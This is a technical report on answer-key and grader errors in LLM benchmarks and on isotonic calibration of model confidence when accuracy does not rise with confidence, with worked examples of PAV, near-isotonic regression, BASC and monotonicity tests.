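Audits of random samples give the best estimate of an evaluation set's overall error rate. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) describes a manual review of 800 random items from a set of questions on UK public-health guidance. About 5.5% were ambiguous or invalid, with a 95% interval of 4.1% to 7.3%. Most of these had another option as good as the one in the answer key. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The rate varies within a benchmark, and *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports that experts found flaws in only 9 of 373 MMLU items (2.4%).

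Experts also make mistakes when they relabel questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compares two independent relabellings of 100 MMLU mathematics questions. The two relabellings agreed on all but one question, where an expert had accidentally replaced the correct answer with a wrong one.

Other audits look for errors where models disagree with the key:

- *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers cybersecurity questions. The researchers flagged an item if at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 flagged items against authoritative sources and found 23.8% of the keys wrong.
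- *From Small to Large* (2026) covers medical exam questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the keys without seeing the other models' answers. On 94 questions, none of twelve models matched the key and at least eight agreed on another answer. The reviewer found 59 of these 94 (63%) wrong, outdated, ambiguous or open to another equally good answer.
- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers statistics exams. Its authors manually checked each question that at most one model had answered correctly. In one exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, they found two wrong keys.

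These percentages describe suspicious items, so they don't apply to whole benchmarks.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more precise test. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, they model the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key as

$$P=c+(d-c)\,\sigma\bigl(a(\theta-b)\bigr),$$

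where *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, *c* is the success rate of very weak models and *d* that of very strong ones. They fit the curve once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. If the second fit is better, stronger models match the key less often, and the key is probably wrong. A hard question with a correct key fits the first curve, because the strongest models begin to get it right.

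The test flagged 874 items. Land and Bikel checked the results against labels that GPT-5.4 had assigned after comparing several strong models' judgments. By those labels, 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the others were mislabelled or subjective. These figures imply that roughly 6% to 7% of all items were flawed and that the test missed over 40% of them.

The number of errors found also depends on who checks. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between pairs of answers. One AI reviewer confirmed 191 errors in the test set. At least two of three reviewers agreed on 118 of them, and all three agreed on 38.

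### How often automatic graders err

A grader can misgrade an answer even when the answer key is correct. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats this as a separate kind of flaw and gives the example of a script that rejects "4.00" because it accepts only "4".

AI graders make more mistakes when the task needs more judgment. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini, which could see the reference answer, agreed with human graders on 90.9%, 94.8% and 93.4% of answers in three mathematics sets. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues had seven open models decide whether students' science answers met individual rubric points. Averaged over the smaller and the larger models, agreement with human grades was between about 69% and 78%, depending on the subject and method. The models were also overconfident, with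 a stated confidence or token probability above 0.8 in 86% of their decisions.

Hayes and colleagues found grading problems in 18 of 12,972 labels (0.14%). Most of their benchmarks were graded by exact or approximate matching of answers to an answer key. Their audit checked the grading, so it does not rule out errors in the keys.

### Where the errors fall

Grading errors are often one-sided. *MAM-AI* (2026) compares five AI judges with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether a medical answer met a criterion. Physicians said yes 77% of the time and GPT-5 nearly 19 percentage points less often, so GPT-5 must have said no in at least about a quarter of the cases where physicians said yes. The largest open models said yes more often than physicians did. Changing the judge can therefore reverse the bias in a calibration map.

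Other errors come from how the benchmark was built. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines a set of medical calculations whose answer keys came partly from GPT-4. The audit found suspect keys in 40 of the 55 question types. Recurring causes included reading the wrong value from a patient's record and code that counted a value twice. Land and Bikel found that errors in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, reappear in later benchmarks built from them. A team that calibrates on one such set and tests on another may use the same wrong keys in both steps.

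Audits find many wrong answer keys among items that strong models miss, but this doesn't prove that people write worse keys for hard questions. A wrong key makes an easy question look hard, because the best models answer correctly and are marked wrong. In Land and Bikel's fits, mislabelled items differed from the others mainly in the strongest models' low success rate, and much less in difficulty.

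The link with confident answers is firmer, and it holds even if wrong keys are spread evenly. If 5% of the keys in a four-option test are wrong, about 7% of the answers marked wrong are actually right when true accuracy is 60%, compared with about 83% when true accuracy is 99%.

Using several AI graders may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two different kinds of AI judge err in the same places. Corrections based on repeated grading assume that graders don't share errors in this way.

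### Noise in the test labels

Ma, Shen, Yang, Hayes and their colleagues took their test grades from the same kind of source as their calibration grades, so their results measure how well a calibration map predicts the grader's decisions, including any consistent mistakes.

Ma and colleagues' grading script probably made such mistakes with their DeepSeek model. The model's developers had trained it to put final answers in a different format from the one the script was written to find. Ma and colleagues believe this is the main reason its measured accuracy was below published figures. After isotonic calibration of its answer-token average on GSM8K, its ECE was 0.012, the lowest of the five models, but ECE doesn't measure how often its answers were actually right.

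Errors in a few percent of the answer keys can't explain a fall in ECE from 0.622 to 0.064, but they could explain small differences, especially for accurate models. Qwen3-8B matched the key on 95.8% of GSM8K questions, so its apparent error rate of 4.2% is no larger than the 5% error rate cited for the labels. For its answer-token average, ECE was 0.015 with isotonic regression and 0.030 with temperature scaling, and corrected labels could reverse that order.

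Yang and colleagues' one bad result is just as uncertain. When a model correctly answers a question with a confidence of 0.95, an error in the answer key raises the squared error for that question by about 0.90. If the key were wrong for 2% of such questions, the Brier score would rise by about 0.018, six times the difference between the raw and calibrated scores on MATH.

Shen found a different kind of flaw before testing. In his version of TruthfulQA, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a program that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. After he shuffled the options, the same program scored 24.8%. With the original order, models that favour the first option would have looked far more accurate than they are. The calibration maps would have been fitted to these inflated accuracies, and a test set with the same flaw would not have revealed the error.

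Label errors affect comparisons between models less than they affect calibration. In *From Small to Large*, removing the 125 flawed questions separated two tied models but otherwise left the order of the twelve models unchanged. However, it raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points, and calibration depends on absolute accuracy.

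## What happens when accuracy does not rise with confidence

For some scores, accuracy falls as confidence rises, over part or all of the range. This pattern, called *non-monotone miscalibration*, violates the one assumption of isotonic calibration. PAV treats the fall like a chance reversal and merges the answers involved, so the map is flat where true accuracy falls.

### Four groups and one merged block

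Suppose a model's answers form four equally large groups. From the lowest confidence to the highest, their true accuracies are 0.75, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.85, and the calibration set is large enough to measure them exactly. PAV merges the first two groups and gives them their average, 0.70. The third group's accuracy is lower than that, so PAV merges it with them, and all three groups get 0.667. The fourth group keeps its 0.85.

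Two thirds of the answers mapped to 0.667 are right, so that value is correct on average, but it is 0.083 too low for the least confident group and 0.067 too high for the third group. The effect of these errors depends on the developer's cutoff for sending an answer. A developer who sends only answers with a probability of at least 0.80 makes the same choices with this map as with the true accuracies. With a cutoff of 0.70, the developer would hold back the least confident group, although 75% of its answers are right.

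If accuracy falls at every step as confidence rises, the whole map is flat. With accuracies of 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.60, PAV merges all four groups at the overall accuracy, 0.7125. The help-desk bot needs a probability of 0.8, so it would send no answers. On the least confident quarter, it would lose an average of 0.85 points per answer by withholding them, compared with 0.60 by sending them.

Flat stretches also make decisions sensitive to tiny changes in the map. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) refitted an isotonic map for a Qwen model on harder mathematics problems, with a cutoff of 0.9 for accepting answers. The map's highest value dropped from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.

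### Calibration survives, but the true curve is lost

Isotonic calibration needs accuracy to rise with confidence in order to recover the true accuracy at every score, but not to calibrate the output, which is an easier goal. Two descriptions of the method that seem to disagree are therefore both right. The survey *Classifier Calibration* calls it sub-optimal when accuracy doesn't rise with confidence, whereas *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) states that it does not rely on monotonicity.

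Dey and colleagues separate the two goals in a theorem. With unlimited data, the best non-decreasing map is always calibrated, and its expected Brier score is

$$N + I + G .$$

Here *N* is the randomness that remains after accounting for everything recorded about the question and answer. *I*, which researchers call *grouping loss*, is the loss from real differences in accuracy between answers with the same score. *G*, the *pooling gap*, is the mean squared distance between the true accuracy curve and the isotonic map. It is zero only if the true curve never falls.

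In the four-group example, *G* is 0.0029. If the groups' raw confidences are 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the raw Brier score is 0.2125. The isotonic map lowers it to 0.1985, and a map that followed the dip exactly would lower it to 0.1956, so the isotonic map achieves 83% of the possible improvement. With enough data it cannot do worse than the raw scores, because leaving the scores unchanged is also a non-decreasing map.

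Calibration also holds on finite samples. For right-or-wrong grades, Rossellini and colleagues prove a guarantee about how closely each block's observed accuracy matches the true average accuracy over the same range of scores. A dip in accuracy inside the block doesn't affect that comparison.

### Why Huber's loss doesn't help

Isotonic calibration merges groups because its map must be non-decreasing, and Huber's loss does not remove that requirement. Under any loss, such a map cannot give the first group 0.75 and the third 0.60.

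With right-or-wrong grades, Huber's loss keeps the same blocks, including the flat stretch, and changes only their values. With δ = 0.5, the merged block moves from 0.667 to 0.75 and the top group from 0.85 to 0.912, so the map is no longer calibrated. The Brier score rises to 0.2047, about the same as for a constant forecast of 0.7125.

With graded scores, Huber's loss can hide a drop in accuracy as confidence rises. If one answer in five in a confident group scores zero and the rest score about 0.80, the group's mean is 0.64, but its Huber estimate with δ = 0.1 is 0.775. Compared with a less confident group that averages 0.80, most of the drop disappears, which helps only if the zeros are grading errors.

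### Dents in the ROC curve

Merging also has a geometric meaning. A ROC curve plots the share of all right answers above a cutoff against the share of all wrong answers above it, as the cutoff falls from the highest score to the lowest. In the four-group example, the curve passes through (0, 0), (0.13, 0.30), (0.48, 0.51), (0.78, 0.74) and (1, 1). It should become steadily flatter, but it steepens again after the third group, which leaves a dent.

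Berta and colleagues prove that the ROC curve after isotonic regression is the convex hull of the original curve. The hull replaces each dent in the curve with a straight line. Here, the line from (0.13, 0.30) to (1, 1) corresponds to the merged block.

The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, merging raises it from 0.538 to 0.584, because a tie counts for more than a wrong order. Putting the groups in the correct order would raise it to 0.630, so merging recovers half of the AUROC lost to the reversal. Merging can never lower the AUROC on the calibration set, but it can on new answers, because some of the dips in accuracy that PAV removes are sampling noise.

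### How reversals arise

Accuracy can rise with confidence on every kind of question and still fall with confidence overall. Suppose each of the four groups contains 60 answers, some to arithmetic questions and some to legal ones.

| Group, by confidence | Arithmetic answers | Arithmetic accuracy | Legal answers | Legal accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 60 | 0.75 | 0 | – | 0.75 |
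| Second | 30 | 0.80 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Third | 10 | 0.85 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Highest | 50 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The model is underconfident about arithmetic and overconfident about law. In the third confidence group, legal questions replace arithmetic ones, and overall accuracy falls even though confidence is higher.

Consistent errors are another cause. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) examines models trained to predict their own accuracy. On several multiple-choice sets, their confidence followed how consistently they chose an answer more closely than how often that answer was right, so it was high both on questions they reliably got right and on many they reliably got wrong. These errors don't always make accuracy fall as confidence rises. If answers with middling confidence are right half the time, high-confidence answers are less accurate only when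 more than half of them are consistent errors.

Accuracy can also fall as confidence rises when the score comes from a different model than the answer. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) scored answers from five Qwen3 reasoning models with the probabilities that each model's base version gave to the full response. The average AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.43, so right answers tended to get lower scores than wrong ones. They attribute this to long reasoning being too different from the text the base models know. An isotonic map of such a score would be mostly flat, even though reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.34 into 0.66.

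Scores that models state themselves are more often uninformative than clearly reversed:

- *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a negative correlation between stated confidence and correctness for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, and a weak positive one (0.119) for Claude Fable 5. The evidence comes from a single unusual task about guessing an author's age.
- *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) covers a small Apple model that runs on the user's device. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100, with an AUROC of 0.471 (95% interval 0.456 to 0.485).
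- *ConfidenceBench* (2026) shows accuracy that hardly changes with confidence for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but a nearly ideal curve for Claude Opus 4.6.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that, on one set of essays, the error rate of a judge model called Jev Score rose from its second-highest confidence band to its highest. On six other sets, its error rate was lower in the highest band than in the lowest. A developer therefore can't assume that accuracy will rise with confidence on one task because it did on another.

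### Calibrating to agreement between answers

Zollo and colleagues use the guarantee that holds without monotonicity in BASC, a method that calibrates reasoning models without any graded answers. Its target is *self-consistency*, the chance that a second, independent response to the same question gives the same final answer.

Estimating the chance that the model would repeat its answer to one question would take many responses. BASC draws only two and records a 1 if they agree and a 0 if they don't. If the model would repeat its answer 70% of the time, the record is a 1 with probability 0.7. Averaging the records over many questions with similar scores therefore gives the average self-consistency at that score. PAV fits a map from the first response's score to these records. After that, a new question needs only one response.

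The score can be the average token probability. A longer version of the method trains a small model to predict agreement from the reasoning model's internal state, then calibrates the small model's predictions on separate questions.

The bound that Rossellini and colleagues prove therefore applies to the map's calibration error with respect to self-consistency, whatever the shape of the true curve. It is too loose to be useful at the sizes tested. With 400 questions, its main factor, $n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log n}$, is about 0.9 before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The bound also doesn't apply to correctness, because a model can repeat a wrong answer.

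The experiments covered 36 combinations of nine models and five data sets, with 400 questions for calibration and 600 for testing. The table gives the averages, measured against correct answers.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC with a learned score, two responses per question | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
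| The same procedure with correct grades | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
| Agreement with 100 new responses at test time | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

On token probabilities, BASC removed about two thirds of the calibration error, and isotonic regression did significantly better than Platt scaling or temperature scaling. AUROC fell slightly because calibration gave some different scores the same value. The learned score had a higher ECE but a lower Brier score, because it separated right answers from wrong ones better.

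BASC worked better on mathematics than on factual questions, with ECEs of 0.045 and 0.094 for the token-probability version. Consistent errors are a likely reason, since even agreement among 100 responses had an ECE of 0.144 on the factual sets. Applying a map fitted on one mathematics set to the other raised the ECE of the token-probability version to 0.140, above the 0.101 of the raw scores.

### Penalising dips instead of forbidding them

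*Near-isotonic regression* lets the map fall, at a price. With $y_i$ for the grades and $r_i$ for the fitted values, in order of confidence, it solves

$$\min_r\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-r_i)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\max(0,\ r_i-r_{i+1}).$$

The penalty λ applies only where fitted accuracy decreases as confidence rises. At λ = 0 the fit reproduces the grades, and at a large enough λ it matches ordinary isotonic regression.

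A modified version of PAV finds the fits for all values of λ in one pass. As λ grows, a block higher than its right neighbour moves down, and one lower than its left neighbour moves up, each at a speed inversely proportional to its size. When blocks meet, they merge and never separate. With 60 answers in each of the four groups and one shared score per group, the fit changes as follows.

| λ | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
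|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 5 or more | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.85 |

With 600 answers per group, removing the dip would take a penalty of 50, so a dip backed by more data needs a larger penalty to remove it. Unlike PAV, fits with intermediate penalties are not exactly calibrated on the data used to fit them. At λ = 3, for example, the least confident group is assigned 0.70, although 75% of its answers are right.

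The remaining problem is choosing λ. *Binary Classifier Calibration using an Ensemble of Near Isotonic Regression Models* (2015) avoids choosing a single value. Its method, ENIR, averages the fits at the values of λ where blocks merge, weighting each fit by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity.

The ENIR experiments include a simulation designed to make isotonic regression fail. A linear classifier had to separate one class of points from another class surrounding it, so its scores ranked the points little better than chance. Isotonic regression had a root mean squared error of 0.46 and an ECE of 0.35, while ENIR had 0.38 and 0.05.

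The ECE of 0.35 is hard to believe. Isotonic output should be nearly calibrated even when accuracy does not rise with confidence, and an average gap of 0.35 would account for at least 0.35² = 0.12 of the mean squared error. The reported total is 0.46² = 0.21, which would leave only 0.09 for all other error, yet ENIR's total is 0.14. The difference in root mean squared error is better evidence, and it shows a real gain from letting the calibration map decrease.

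The gains were less consistent on 40 real data sets. On root mean squared error, ENIR ranked significantly better on average than isotonic regression for logistic regression and naive Bayes, but not for support vector machines. On ECE, only the naive Bayes result was significant. Ranks don't show how large the improvements were. The calibration maps were also fitted on the classifiers' own training data, and half of the sets had more than 1,800 items, so the results are weak evidence about small calibration sets.

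### Real dips and chance dips

On a small set, a real dip in accuracy looks the same as one caused by chance. If the first three groups each had 60 answers and a true accuracy of 0.667, their observed accuracies would still be out of order about four times in five. About one time in twenty, the third group's accuracy would be at least 0.15 below the first group's, which is as large as the fall in the example.

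Merging can therefore be better even when the dip is real. If the true accuracies are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.60, separate values for the three groups have an expected squared error of about 0.218/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers per group. One shared value has a third of that chance error, plus a fixed 0.0039 from ignoring the dip. The shared value has the lower expected error when *n* is below about 37, or roughly 150 answers across all four groups. At 60 answers per group, separate values are better, with an expected error of 0.0036 against 0.0051.

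Berta and colleagues used a forest cover data set to compare isotonic regression with a scheme that repeatedly halved its bins and let the values go up or down. As the bins became finer, the unrestricted scheme overfitted the calibration set and its log loss on new data rose. Isotonic regression stopped splitting near its best test result and reached a lower log loss with fewer bins.

Two earlier results fit this pattern. Alasalmi and colleagues' near-isotonic maps rarely helped on small held-out sets, and CalArena's averaged bins, which weren't required to rise with confidence, did poorly on the Brier score. Penalizing dips limits this noise better than having no constraint, but 100 answers are too few for ENIR to determine which dips to keep.

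### A test for a real dip

*Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) provides a test for whether accuracy really falls as confidence rises. For every run of answers with neighbouring scores, the test computes exact upper and lower confidence bounds on accuracy. If accuracy never falls, a run's lower bound must also hold for all higher scores, and its upper bound for all lower scores. The test rejects monotonicity if a lower bound from lower scores exceeds an upper bound from higher scores. Half of the largest such excess is a lower confidence limit on the size of the fall.

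Four groups have ten possible runs, each with a lower and an upper bound. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, each of the twenty bounds may fail only 0.25% of the time. If the observed accuracies equal the true ones, the first group's lower bound exceeds the third group's upper bound only once each group has about 300 answers, or 1,200 in total.

With many distinct scores, there are far more runs, and the test needs more data. In simulations, the true curve fell by different amounts in the middle of the range. The table shows how often the test detected the fall.

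| Fall in true accuracy | 512 items | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 1% | 14% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.21 | 0% | 1% | 13% | 85% | 100% |
| 0.14 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 71% |

The test is very conservative. It raised no false alarms for a curve that never fell, but a pass on a few hundred answers is almost no evidence that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. A developer can make a real fall easier to detect by dividing the scores into a few groups before looking at the grades, or by testing a single suspected fall. With one comparison chosen in advance, about 120 answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall in accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60.

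The test does find real reversals in large datasets. In data on a million births, it rejected monotonicity for one of three models that predicted low birth weight. That model assumed that the week of gestation had a constant effect, and the problem was in its predictions between 0.1% and 2.7%.

### Separate maps for different kinds of question

When the dip comes from a mixture of question types, a single map that is allowed to fall fixes only part of the problem. In the arithmetic and law example, the isotonic map has a Brier score of 0.1985, and a map that follows the dip has 0.1956. With enough data, separate isotonic maps for the two types would reach 0.1838, about five times the improvement gained by following the dip. They also remove the grouping loss, because an arithmetic answer and a legal answer with the same confidence no longer get the same probability. Neither map needs to fall,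 since accuracy rises with confidence within each type.

*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies this idea to language models, learning the groups from data and fitting a separate isotonic map for each. Its motivation is that even a perfectly calibrated score can be far from the true accuracy on some kinds of question.

However, each map has less data. Of the 240 answers in the example, 90 are legal and only 10 of those are in the most confident group, so one wrong grade in that group moves its observed accuracy by ten percentage points. The developer also has to recognise the type of each new question. The developer should choose the types without looking at the grades used to fit the maps, because otherwise some types will reflect chance patterns.

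Dey and colleagues measured how much relying on a single confidence score can worsen predictions of whether an answer is correct. They trained predictors that used a model's internal state as well as its answer probabilities, and compared each predictor with the non-decreasing function of the original score that best fit it. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, using the predictor directly lowered the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models. On a school-science test, the improvement was clear for only one of the four.
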